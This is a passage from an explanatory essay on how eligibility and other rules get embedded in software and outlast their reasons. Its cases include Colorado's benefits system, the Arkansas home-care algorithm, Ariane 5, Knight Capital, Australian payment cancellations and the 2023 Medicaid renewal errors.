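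Skipping the procedure also means nobody has to write down a rationale. An agency that consulted the public on whether Ruth's February should count would have to explain its answer, but a programmer can settle the matter with an IF statement and no explanation. Once that programmer leaves, there may be nobody who knows the reason for the rule. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, cites a state agency's more recent claim that its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If that claim is accurate, there may never have been a programmer who chose a reading of the rules and could explain it.

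Agencies can issue interpretative rules, which clarify existing norms, without notice and comment, and this exception might cover many of these choices. A lawyer for the invented agency could say that counting February merely clarifies the words "three months". Citron accepts that such coded changes would arguably be exempt, but objects that people who can't read the code can't tell whether it clarifies a rule or creates one. Interpretative rules are also supposed to leave the agency's discretion intact, and the exception seems a poor fit for a program that leaves very little by denying Ruth's claim automatically.

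Requests for the code may also fail. Texas officials refused to release the data model behind their benefits system, TIERS, saying that computer code was not public information. The state's attorney general agreed, finding that its release would reveal confidential information about clients. Citron replies that the part of the code containing the rules has no personal details. People can appeal decisions, but hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. The systems in Texas and Colorado also kept no record of the facts and law behind each step of a decision, so people appealing could not easily find which step was wrong.

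Notice and comment is hard to rely on here because programmers often change a rule without realizing it, and an agency can't announce a change it doesn't know about. Citron recognizes that the older procedures are not enough and proposes quality control of the systems to make up for some of what automation has removed.

### Colorado's 900 incorrect rules

The Colorado Benefits Management System, or CBMS, decided claims for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. EDS designed it, while state programmers wrote the decision tables that contained the eligibility rules. After a trial of only twenty days in a few counties, Colorado put the system into use across the state. Citron reports that programmers embedded more than 900 incorrect rules in it between September 2004 and April 2007. Her source is the system's own release notes, which record corrections to the decision tables. They include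 these:

| What the program did | What the law provided |
|---|---|
| Applied income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer | Neither federal nor state law authorized those limits |
| Denied Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | Federal law did not permit this |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | Under state law, a drug conviction disqualified someone only if the court had found misuse of food stamps |
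| Refused to count phone bills as a household expense for food stamps | Federal rules allowed the deduction |
| Gave food stamps to college students working under 20 hours a week | Federal law excluded them |

The last error gave people benefits they were not entitled to, so a wish to save money can't explain all the mistakes. In a 2005 review, a consultant blamed the incorrect rules partly on programmers who had misinterpreted policy. But a list of corrections doesn't show how each error arose, and some of the 900 may have been typing mistakes. The figure is therefore better evidence of how far code can differ from the law than of how often programmers consciously interpret the law.

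Citron estimates that the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations in this period. A state audit found at least one error in 72% of the food-stamp applications it sampled and in 41% of the Medicaid cases, though some of the errors may have had causes other than badly coded rules. Caseworkers were supposed to review the computer's decisions before they became final. Citron thinks this did little good because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it.

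Staff who knew that a rule was wrong sometimes entered fictitious data to get the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's faults. The cancer rule stayed in place for about two years after it became known, even though newspapers had reported it. Citron notes that agencies are often slow to add new law to their systems, so a coded rule can also be wrong because the law has changed.

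### The Arkansas home-care formula

In Arkansas, the coding errors came to light only through lawsuits. The state's Department of Human Services pays for carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and dressing. According to Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, nurses used to visit people to assess how much care they needed. In 2016 the department replaced these assessments with an algorithm, hoping to save money. The algorithm calculated people's weekly hours of care from their answers to a survey about their abilities and health. The scheme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The disabled people who sued in state court alleged that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, as summarized in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

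During the litigation, advocates discovered that the company implementing the algorithm had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reported that this had lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Calo and Citron, citing testimony in a related federal case, write that officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. The department and its partners had missed the errors and often lacked the expertise to find them.

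Some of the bad results may have come from mistakes made before coding began. Calo and Citron describe an amputee whose hours fell because the system recorded "no foot problems". If a survey asks only whether a person's feet have problems, someone with no feet can answer truthfully and get the best score. A programmer could code that question exactly as specified and still produce an absurd result.

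In May 2018 a state judge barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the formula until it had properly adopted a rule. According to the department's website, the court found that the public notice had not referred to the specific nature and significance of the change in method. This supports Citron's view that replacing people's judgement with code can amount to making a new rule, and it means the usual rulemaking procedure can apply to code if someone sues.

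Soon after the ruling, the department adopted an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. The judge held it in contempt, but the state's supreme court overturned that finding five to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department then adopted a new rule while its appeal was pending, and the lower court lifted the ban, according to the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Proper notice gives people a chance to object, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will be good or that anyone will check the code. In a later dispute over cuts in the same scheme, the department agreed to pay $460,000 and change its practices, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

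People disagree about whether those affected must be able to understand such a formula. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article on the website of IHPI, a University of Michigan health policy institute, a critic named Eppink argues that a system too complex to explain to the people it affects is not working as it should. Brant Fries, a public health professor whose assessment systems states have used, calls that argument "really strange". He sympathizes with the people in Arkansas who lost hours of care, and says he recommends keeping existing recipients on their old terms or adjusting their care gradually. That would soften the effect of a change but would not help anyone find a coding error.

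### Deliberate encoding in British pensions

Programmers sometimes encode a contentious rule because officials want it. In *Hacking the Cis-tem*, the historian Mar Hicks (2019) used British government records to study how the Ministry of Pensions and National Insurance treated transgender people. From the 1950s to the 1970s, hundreds of transgender people wrote to the government, mostly to this ministry, about their records and benefits. Workers had to show employers a National Insurance card with their birth name and gender, so a card that didn't match how they lived could make it very hard to find a job.

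For years officials would change some of these cards by treating the original entry on the birth certificate as a mistake, though Hicks found that their decisions were often arbitrary and tended to favour white-collar professionals. The ministry then moved its records onto computers, including a machine that handled more than 32 million accounts, and stopped allowing the changes. According to a memo from the mid-1970s, a new card might encourage someone to believe that the department accepted the "change of sex". In letters to applicants, the department instead gave the reason that employers no longer needed to see the card.

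In the system, the account of each transgender person known to the ministry carried a special indicator. It triggered "compatibility check failures", which removed the account from normal processing and sent it to a special section, where staff handled it at least partly by hand. Hicks argues that this was unnecessary, because officials already had written instructions for what they called "run of the mill" cases and could have had them programmed. In Hicks's view, the ministry designed the failures to keep treating these people as exceptions, which made delays and refusals more likely.

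Judging by the records, the ministry almost certainly marked the accounts on purpose, but its motive for handling them differently is less certain. Privacy may have been part of the reason, since the ministry also treated these files as sensitive and kept them from junior staff. The memo about the cards is much clearer evidence of intent. Officials knew the reason for that policy and had written it down, but the people it affected received a different explanation.

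### When encoded rules are an improvement

The Dutch officials who considered a student's sewing or car were also making policy, and these things can't count against a student if the program doesn't record them. Bovens and Zouridis point out that a caseworker's personal biases no longer affect the outcome once the system decides. They cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. In that research, most errors occurred when software supported only part of a decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles on the subject in *Digital discretion* and suggest that using technology to influence or replace officials' discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

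Code can also be easier to check than a caseworker's judgement. Citron could report 900 incorrect rules in Colorado because the state had kept a written record of its corrections, but nobody could list every time a caseworker had misread the law. Once programmers fix a decision table, the correction applies to every later claim. Retraining hundreds of caseworkers would take longer and might not work on all of them.

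But applying a rule evenly is only an advantage if the rule is lawful and the system records the facts that matter. Colorado's program consistently applied limits that no law authorized, and a fixed Dutch traffic fine stayed the same even when a sign was missing. The British system could treat every marked account identically and still be unfair, because marking them was itself unfair. Bovens and Zouridis therefore recommend hardship clauses, which would let people raise circumstances that the system does not record.

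The rules can be inspected only if somebody outside the agency can obtain them and somebody has the skill to understand them. Texas refused to give outsiders its rules, and Arkansas officials lacked the skill to understand theirs. Caseworkers' decisions can also be inspected to some extent. In Dutch agencies, superiors signed off on decisions, and people could lodge objections or go to court, where an official might have to give reasons.

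Bovens and Zouridis propose that agencies publish their electronic forms, decision trees and checklists, and that parliaments review how designers have translated the law. If the invented agency published these, a claimant's lawyer could find the 26-day limit and challenge it in court, and the agency would have to look for a reason for the limit.

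## Why does old code stay when nobody can explain it?

If a court ordered the invented agency to explain its 26-day limit, the staff would search the code and whatever manuals and memos they still had. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued that such documents can't replace the people who wrote the program.

### What the programmers know

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that programmers mainly build up an understanding of how the program handles some part of the world, and that the code and documents are secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

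A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can see how it resembles what the program already does, and therefore where it belongs. Naur holds that documents never record all of this knowledge.

His main example is a compiler. Group A had written one that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A supplied the annotated code, many written design discussions and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, instead of using facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

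Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible but that a mass of additions had made it useless. Naur explains that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce correct results. Only someone who has the theory of the program can tell which of them fit the design, so a program can decay for years while passing every test.

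Naur also argues that better documents wouldn't solve the problem, because a programmer judging a change has to recognize that a new situation is like an old one. He thinks rules can't capture that kind of likeness, just as they can't capture the likeness between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, so its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive only by working closely with people who already have the theory. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documents alone. He then softens this, saying that revival is costly at best and may produce a theory that differs from the original. He would prefer a new team to discard the code and solve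 the problem afresh.

Naur's cases came from his own experience or from people he knew. They show that good documents fell short, but not that no document could ever be enough. Group B did finish its compiler. A single rationale is also much easier to write down than a whole theory, and a note that a tape arrived every 26 days would fit in one comment. It is harder to write down what will happen elsewhere if somebody deletes the rule, which the agency needs to know before it can act.

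### Why programs change while old rules stay

Old rules survive in programs even though organizations change those programs constantly. Meir Lehman began studying such changes at IBM in 1969, and developed a set of "laws of software evolution" with Laszlo Belady and others. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces how the wording of the laws changed over the years. According to the law of continuing change, a program in use must keep changing or it becomes less and less useful, until people judge it cheaper to replace. The law of increasing complexity holds that these changes damage a large program's structure unless someone works to prevent it. According to a later law, programs also keep growing.

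In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman (1980) attributed the pressure for change to a program's relationship with its surroundings. Programmers can finish a program that solves a fixed, exactly specified problem, but not one that forms part of a human activity, such as paying benefits, because the activity keeps changing. Installing the program also changes the activity, as Lehman remarked in a passage that Godfrey (2013) quotes.

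The first version of Lehman's laws was based on a single IBM operating system, OS/360. Herraiz and colleagues list nine later studies of open-source software, and all nine support the laws of continuing change and continuing growth. Only one, a qualitative review of eight projects, supports the law of increasing complexity. The others mostly measured size and growth, and critics dispute whether such measures can test what Lehman meant. Still, it is unsafe to assume that every program becomes harder to change as it ages.

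A program can keep changing and still contain very old rules, because the law of continuing change describes whole programs. Programmers can alter a program every week and never touch one particular test in it. If the program also keeps growing, much of the new code must go in beside the old. In another article from the same period, Lehman points out that changes happen only when people make them, in response to fault reports and user requests. Claimants who don't know that a rule exists can't report it as a fault, so the programmers may never get a request to look at it.

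### Hyrum's law

Even when someone wants to remove a rule, other programs may depend on it in ways nobody planned. Programmers call one version of this problem Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. It concerns an API, the interface through which one program uses another. According to the law, as Feathers quotes it in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, once an API has enough users, each behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever the API's makers promised.

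Suppose the agency's payment program writes out each day's payments in order of claimant number, though its documentation doesn't specify an order. A programmer in another office notices the order and writes a program that prints one letter per claimant by combining neighbouring entries. Years later, someone speeds up the payment program in a way that changes the order, and some claimants get four letters. The payment program still works as documented, but the agency has to restore the old order or repair the letter program.

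Feathers observes that users, in software and elsewhere, can force a system's makers to keep compatibility they never wanted. A search of the code may not reveal in advance that the letter program depends on the payment program. Even a design structure matrix would miss this dependency, because the letter program only reads a file and calls no function in the payment program.

Hyrum's law is an engineer's observation, and "enough users" is too vague to test. If only three other programs use an internal program, they probably don't rely on its every quirk. But the agency will be cautious if it can't rule out hidden dependencies, even if there are few of them.

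### The cost of removing a rule

An agency can have sound financial reasons to keep a rule that nobody understands. Suppose that an unexplained rule costs $2,000 a year to keep, mostly in programmers' time, and that a failure after its removal would cost $5 million. Over ten years, ignoring interest and inflation, removal would save $20,000. If p is the probability that removal causes the failure, the expected loss is p × $5 million. Removal therefore pays only if

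p × 5,000,000 < 20,000, or p < 0.004.

So the agency should remove the rule only if the chance of failure is below 0.4%. Suppose its staff guess 2%. The expected loss is then $100,000, five times the saving, so they keep the rule. If the programmer who wrote it were still there, she might explain that it dealt with a tape the agency no longer uses and that no other program reads its results. With that knowledge, the staff might lower their estimate to 0.1%. The expected loss would then be $5,000, a quarter of the saving, so they would remove the rule even though the code is the same.

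Experience removing rules won't easily replace the programmer's knowledge. If each removal carried a 0.4% risk of failure, about 750 in a row would still succeed 5% of the time, so the agency would need around 750 comparable removals without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was lower than that. Few agencies have removed that many rules, and the removals wouldn't be fully comparable because no two rules are quite alike.

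The agency could switch the rule off for one claim in a hundred to see what happens, but if this trial cost $30,000 to set up, it would cost more than removing the rule could ever save. If the agency kept 500 such rules for the same reason, they would cost $1 million a year in total, even if each decision to keep one was sensible. A single trial covering many rules would be a better investment.

The result depends especially on two of the invented figures, the cost of a failure and the cost of keeping the rule. If staff could notice the problem and restore the rule within an hour, a failure might cost only $50,000, and removing the rule would save money on average at any risk of failure below 40%. The ten-year cost of keeping the rule, $20,000, leaves out harm to anyone outside the agency. If the rule delayed 500 claims a year and each delay cost the claimant $100, that total would rise to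 $520,000, and removal would be worthwhile at any risk below 10.4%. Claimants would bear the added $500,000, so it would not appear in the agency's budget.

The calculation resembles the advice known as Chesterton's fence. The English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. Chesterton answered that the reformer should first find out what the fence was for. This is good advice when someone can find out. But if the builders have gone and left no record, that may be impossible, and a useless fence would have to stay for ever. Under the calculation, the agency only has to know that removal is unlikely to do much harm. It could learn that from a trial without discovering the original purpose.

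### Four conditions for a durable rule

These arguments suggest four conditions that make an embedded rule durable:

- Its authors left without passing on the rationale, so nobody can check whether the reason still holds.
- The machine enforces it, so it stays in force even when everyone has forgotten it.
- Much else depends on it, which makes a mistaken removal expensive.
- Testing its removal is costly, so the staff stay uncertain about the risk.

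A rule doesn't need all four conditions to last. Many old rules survive because the law still requires them or because people still find them useful. The conditions matter most for rules that are no longer required or useful. They also help show what might make a rule easier to remove. For example, an easy way to test removals could make up for a missing rationale.

### How long lines of code last

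Code does not usually last for decades. In *Software evolution*, Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021) studied 89 repositories, which are archives that record every change to a project's code. They analysed 3.3 billion events in the lives of lines and tokens, the smaller elements, such as names and numbers, that make up a line. The median line lasted about 2.4 years before someone modified or deleted it. They call this "durable", but it is very short compared with the age of the 60-year-old system in GAO's review.

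They also found that young lines are the most likely to change. The risk that a surviving line will change, which statisticians call the hazard rate, falls over time. They describe the pattern with a Weibull distribution, a standard formula for lifetimes. With a median of 2.4 years, the share of lines that survive to age t is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/2.4)^k).

If k is 1, the risk stays the same at every age, and if k is below 1, it falls. The table below uses k = 0.5, an invented value that gives round numbers:

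| Age of the lines | Share left if the risk falls (k = 0.5) | Share left if the risk is constant (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 years | 50% | 50% |
| 9.6 years | 25% | 6.25% |
| 21.6 years | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 38.4 years | 6.25% | 0.0015% |

Half the lines disappear within 2.4 years in both columns. If the risk of disappearing falls as a line ages, one line in 16 is still there after 38 years, whereas with a constant risk almost none would be. With a falling risk, a line that has lasted 9.6 years has an even chance of lasting another 12. So an old system can contain a lot of very old code even if most code is short-lived.

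Anyone who examines a program from 1988 sees only the lines that survived, not the many that programmers replaced in the first few years. Because of this selection effect, the surviving lines are not evidence that code written in 1988 was generally hard to change, or that code written today will last as long.

The risk can also fall with age without any line becoming harder to remove, because the lines most likely to change go first. Suppose that half the lines in a program deal with something that changes often and have a 50% chance of changing each year, while the other half have a 1% chance. In the first year, about 25% of all lines change. After five years, nearly all the lines in the first half have been changed, and fewer than 3% of the remaining original lines change each year.

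Looking across projects, Spinellis and colleagues found no factor that strongly influenced how long lines of code last. The programming language made no significant difference, nor did the developers' experience or how long they had been with the project. The project's size and age correlated only slightly with how long its lines lasted. These findings don't support the idea that code lasts because its authors have left, but they don't test it directly, since the time a developer has spent on a project doesn't show whether they are still there to answer questions.

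A rule can also last much longer than the lines of code that express it, or stop working while those lines remain. Renaming a variable changes every line that contains it, but the program may still apply exactly the same rule. A check can stay in the code long after a change elsewhere has stopped the program from ever reaching it.

### Turnover and abandoned projects

Abandoned projects make the lifetimes of lines of code harder to interpret. A draft of the study described all the lines in certain projects as dying young. In the published *Review History*, a reviewer objected that these lines were still there, perhaps in a "zombie state", because the project had been discontinued and nobody had removed them. Code can last indefinitely in an archive because nobody works on it. If nobody runs it either, its rules affect no one. Trouble arises when people still run a program they no longer understand,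 which Naur calls a dead program.

Many open-source projects depend on very few people. Herraiz and colleagues discuss a study by Stefan Koch of 8,621 projects on SourceForge, a website that hosts open-source software. Of these projects, 67.5% had only ever had one developer. If that developer leaves without training a successor, the program is dead by Naur's definition, however good the code is. But many SourceForge projects were small or abandoned hobby projects, so the figure can't be applied to banks or government agencies.

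A large organization can keep using a program after losing the theory of it. The turnover among the engineers of Windows Vista shows how much a large program can depend on newcomers learning from very few people. It doesn't prove that the theory was lost, since the earlier engineers may have passed it on or stayed elsewhere in the company.

None of these figures tests the four conditions. To test them, researchers would have to follow individual rules, record when their authors left, and compare the rules that lasted with similar ones that didn't. Accident investigations can't supply rates, but they show in detail why particular pieces of old code stayed.

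### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It was carrying four scientific satellites, according to the European Space Agency's first notice of the loss, *Flight 501 failure* (1996). The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the explosion to a function that had no purpose after liftoff (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

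The function was part of the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movements. It aligned the system before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. This calculation works only while the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless in flight, but the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

Engineers originally had a good reason for this. More than ten years earlier, those working on an older Ariane worried that someone might halt the countdown in its last few seconds. A normal realignment took at least 45 minutes, which could use up a short launch window. The engineers therefore let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control after a halt. The feature proved useful once, in 1989.

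Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the function. Its engineers kept it "for commonality reasons", and the board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to. This resembles the reasoning in the removal calculation, but here caution was enough to keep the function even though its purpose hadn't been lost. The board could still explain it in detail.

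The justification for another decision was less visible. The software converted certain measurements from 64-bit numbers into 16-bit integers, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error during conversion, but they protected only four because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. They believed the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. One of these, horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The bias had stayed within its limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

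About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, horizontal bias exceeded the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit ran the same software and failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

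The board found no reference in the source code to the reason for leaving the three variables unprotected. The partners had agreed on the decision, but the volume of documents obscured it from outside reviewers. The code hadn't materially changed, but the rocket's trajectory had, and this changed the relation between the code and the world that Naur puts at the centre of a program's theory. The engineers had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

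The specification also contributed to the failure. It required the whole unit to shut down after any such error because it assumed that failures would be random hardware faults that a backup could handle. Lions and the board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off and, more generally, running no software function in flight unless it was needed. Engineers would then have to justify keeping a function, whereas usually they only have to justify removing one. The board also asked engineers to give justification documents the same attention as code.

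### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroking firm that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to an SEC press release (2013).

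Knight's order router took a customer's order, called a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the markets until it had bought or sold enough shares. An old function called Power Peg did this using a counter, which stopped it when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. They didn't test Power Peg again, so they didn't discover that it would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

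In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

When trading began, orders with the flag set reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened that morning, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on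 those servers too, so they began sending child orders as well.

Power Peg was code that nobody needed and nobody had removed. It had not been enforcing a rule before that morning, so it isn't an example of an embedded rule that lasted because people feared to remove it. The failure also happened during an attempt to replace it. The SEC blamed Knight's missing controls, including the lack of a check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A simple limit on the total might have stopped the losses early, whatever code was on the servers.

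The disaster also weakens the assumption that a quick way to restore old code makes removing it safer. This is true only if the old code still works as people expect. Knight's staff went back to the previous version under pressure, and that version had the fault in it.

Both accidents show that the calculation left something out, because keeping old code can cause failures too. Let q be the probability that keeping the rule causes a $5 million failure over the ten years. Removal then pays if

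p × 5,000,000 < 20,000 + q × 5,000,000, or p < q + 0.004.

If q is 1%, the agency should remove the old rule if the risk of doing so is below 1.4%. Two famous disasters can't show how large q usually is, because investigators rarely write reports about disused code that causes no harm. The agency would have to estimate q for its own program, which requires knowing which changes in the law, the machines or the surrounding programs could make the rule dangerous.

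## What happens in benefit systems when rules outlast their reasons?

A change in the law can make a program unlawful without any change to its code. This happened in Australia in April 2022, and investigators later worked out how two government agencies missed it.

### Australia's automatic cancellations

Australians who receive income support while looking for work have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Under a scheme that began in 2018, a largely automated system handles the penalties for people who don't. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that someone who keeps missing tasks without a valid reason collects demerits and can end up in the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the payment is cancelled, and the person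 must wait four weeks and apply again.

Before the third penalty, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefit, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the system cancelled the payment at once. In the style of the earlier COBOL examples, the rule came to this:

```
IF REASONABLE-EXCUSE = "N"
    MOVE "CANCEL" TO PAYMENT-STATUS
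END-IF
```

In 2018 this matched the law, which said that the government "must" impose the penalty. In April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". From then on, an official who found no reasonable excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was an appropriate response. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. A lawful program would have needed a second condition:

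```
IF REASONABLE-EXCUSE = "N" AND OFFICIAL-CHOICE = "CANCEL"
    MOVE "CANCEL" TO PAYMENT-STATUS
END-IF
```

Nobody added one. The system went on cancelling payments as before, and the officials who used it didn't consider the new question either.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, thought the amendment would bring the law closer to existing practice and did not intend to change how the scheme worked. Its policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how much of the process ran automatically, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied, so neither compared what the code did with what the law would require. In April 2021, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would do and called it "critically important" to discuss this. After a meeting, DEWR repeated that processes would stay the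 same, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

Later checks were unlikely to catch the error. Services Australia had a quality system for finding decisions that the law didn't support, but its staff believed the law supported automatic cancellation. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, which nobody had changed.

Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft of it in March 2024, and stopped the cancellations that July. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's view, DEWR chose to leave the risk with job seekers instead of bearing it itself. The removal calculation similarly left out harm to claimants.

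The system cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). Another 45 people lost payments after the pause, which didn't cover a related section of the law. The numbers are small for a national scheme, but these people were already living below a common estimate of the poverty line.

The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the whole system and reported in June 2025 that it could not vouch for the decisions the system produced. The 2022 law had also required the head of DEWR to issue protections for people who use its digital services, but more than three years later there was only a draft. According to its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, including one not to resume the cancellations until its systems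 complied with the law. It also accepted those addressed to it in the Ombudsman's second report that December, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

In this case, a rule clearly outlasted its reason. The rule existed because the statute contained the word "must", and Parliament had removed that word. But nobody had forgotten the rule, and the code was only four years old. A comment explaining the rule would have helped only if someone had read it when the law changed. An index showing which code applied each section of the statute would probably have been more useful.

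### Seventeen years of misdated income

Services Australia also applied an unlawful calculation for much longer. People on income support may do some paid work, and their benefit for each fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight. But an employer's pay period often covers parts of two benefit fortnights, so the agency used a method called income apportionment to assign income to each fortnight. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's Investigation* (2023), this method relied on a misinterpretation of the Social Security Act 1991 and put some people's income in the wrong fortnight, from at least 2003 until the law changed on 7 December 2020.

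An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. Anna does all her work in the first of two fortnights, but her payslip covers parts of both, and the agency divides her pay equally between them:

| Anna's pay | Benefit if all of it counts in the first fortnight | Benefit if the agency splits it | Error |
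|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $275 + $500 = $775 | $425 + $425 = $850 | $75 too much |
| $1,500 | $0 + $500 = $500 | $200 + $200 = $400 | $100 too little |

Splitting the smaller amount lets Anna use the $150 allowance twice, so she gets too much and may later owe a debt. Splitting the larger amount gives her too little, because it reduces two fortnights' payments. The correct method takes away only one, since her benefit can't fall below zero.

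Errors like these are hard to spot because every figure looks reasonable. To notice one, Anna would have to know the law and the days on which she earned the money. That may help explain why the practice lasted about 17 years. In *Lessons in lawfulness*, Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson (2023) explains that it surfaced after a tribunal sent some debts back to the agency to be recalculated. He distinguishes the practice from the income averaging central to Robodebt, a notorious Australian debt-recovery scheme.

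The calculation ended because the government changed the law to make reporting income simpler. That reform corrected future payments but left all the past ones to sort out. Services Australia then stopped raising the debts in question in July 2021, according to the Department of Social Services. The two agencies had been working on the problem since 2021 but first told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about it in February 2023. By then, Services Australia had identified about 100,000 potentially affected cases. The agencies accepted 11 of the Ombudsman's recommendations and part of another, according to the Ombudsman's *Income apportionment*.

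Software's role is less clear. The Ombudsman blamed the way the agency read the Act, and trained staff with calculators could have passed on the same reading for years. The case is good evidence that a large agency can apply a mistaken rule for a very long time, but weaker evidence that code kept the rule in place.

### Medicaid renewals in 2023

A rule can also be wrong from the start if a program applies it to the wrong unit. US states regularly check whether people on Medicaid and the related Children's Health Insurance Program still qualify. InsuranceNewsNet's *500K have Medicaid coverage restored after computer problem fixed* explains that federal rules require states to try first to confirm this with reliable data they already hold, such as wage records. If the data show that someone still qualifies, the state renews that person's coverage automatically, without requiring a form.

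In many states, the program ran this check on whole families when it should have checked each person. This matters because children often qualify at higher incomes than their parents, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, as quoted in ACA Signups' *CMS reinstating Medicaid/CHIP coverage for half a million kids & adults*.

Suppose a mother and her son live on $3,000 a month, and the income limit for health insurance is $2,500 for her and $5,000 for him. The state's wage records already show that the boy qualifies. If the program checks each person separately, it renews his coverage and asks only the mother for more information. If it checks the family as one unit, the mother's result holds up the boy's renewal too, and both renewals depend on the family returning a form. If the form goes to an old address, the boy loses his insurance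 even though the state had proof that he qualified.

CMS called this a programming error, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. That doesn't explain how so many states came to have the same error. Programmers may have carried over the household as the unit from an older benefit that did treat families that way, or several states may have bought systems from the same contractor. Citron found that one firm had served 20 states' Medicaid systems, which makes a shared source plausible but doesn't prove that these states got the error that way.

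The error was also easy to mistake for an ordinary paperwork problem. HealthDay's *Medicaid reinstated for nearly 500,000 children and families* (2023) reported that by September 2023 at least 7.2 million people had lost coverage in that year's renewals, most of them for "procedural reasons" such as an unreturned form. In those totals, a child whom the program should have renewed automatically would look like any other child whose parents hadn't returned the form.

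On 30 August 2023, CMS wrote to every state about the problem. Within about three weeks, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had acknowledged it. The American Hospital Association (2023) reported that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage and that the affected states had paused procedural removals for those affected. CMS (2023) also published a preliminary assessment of each state's compliance. Some of those who regained coverage may since have lost it, because reinstatement didn't establish that they all still qualified.

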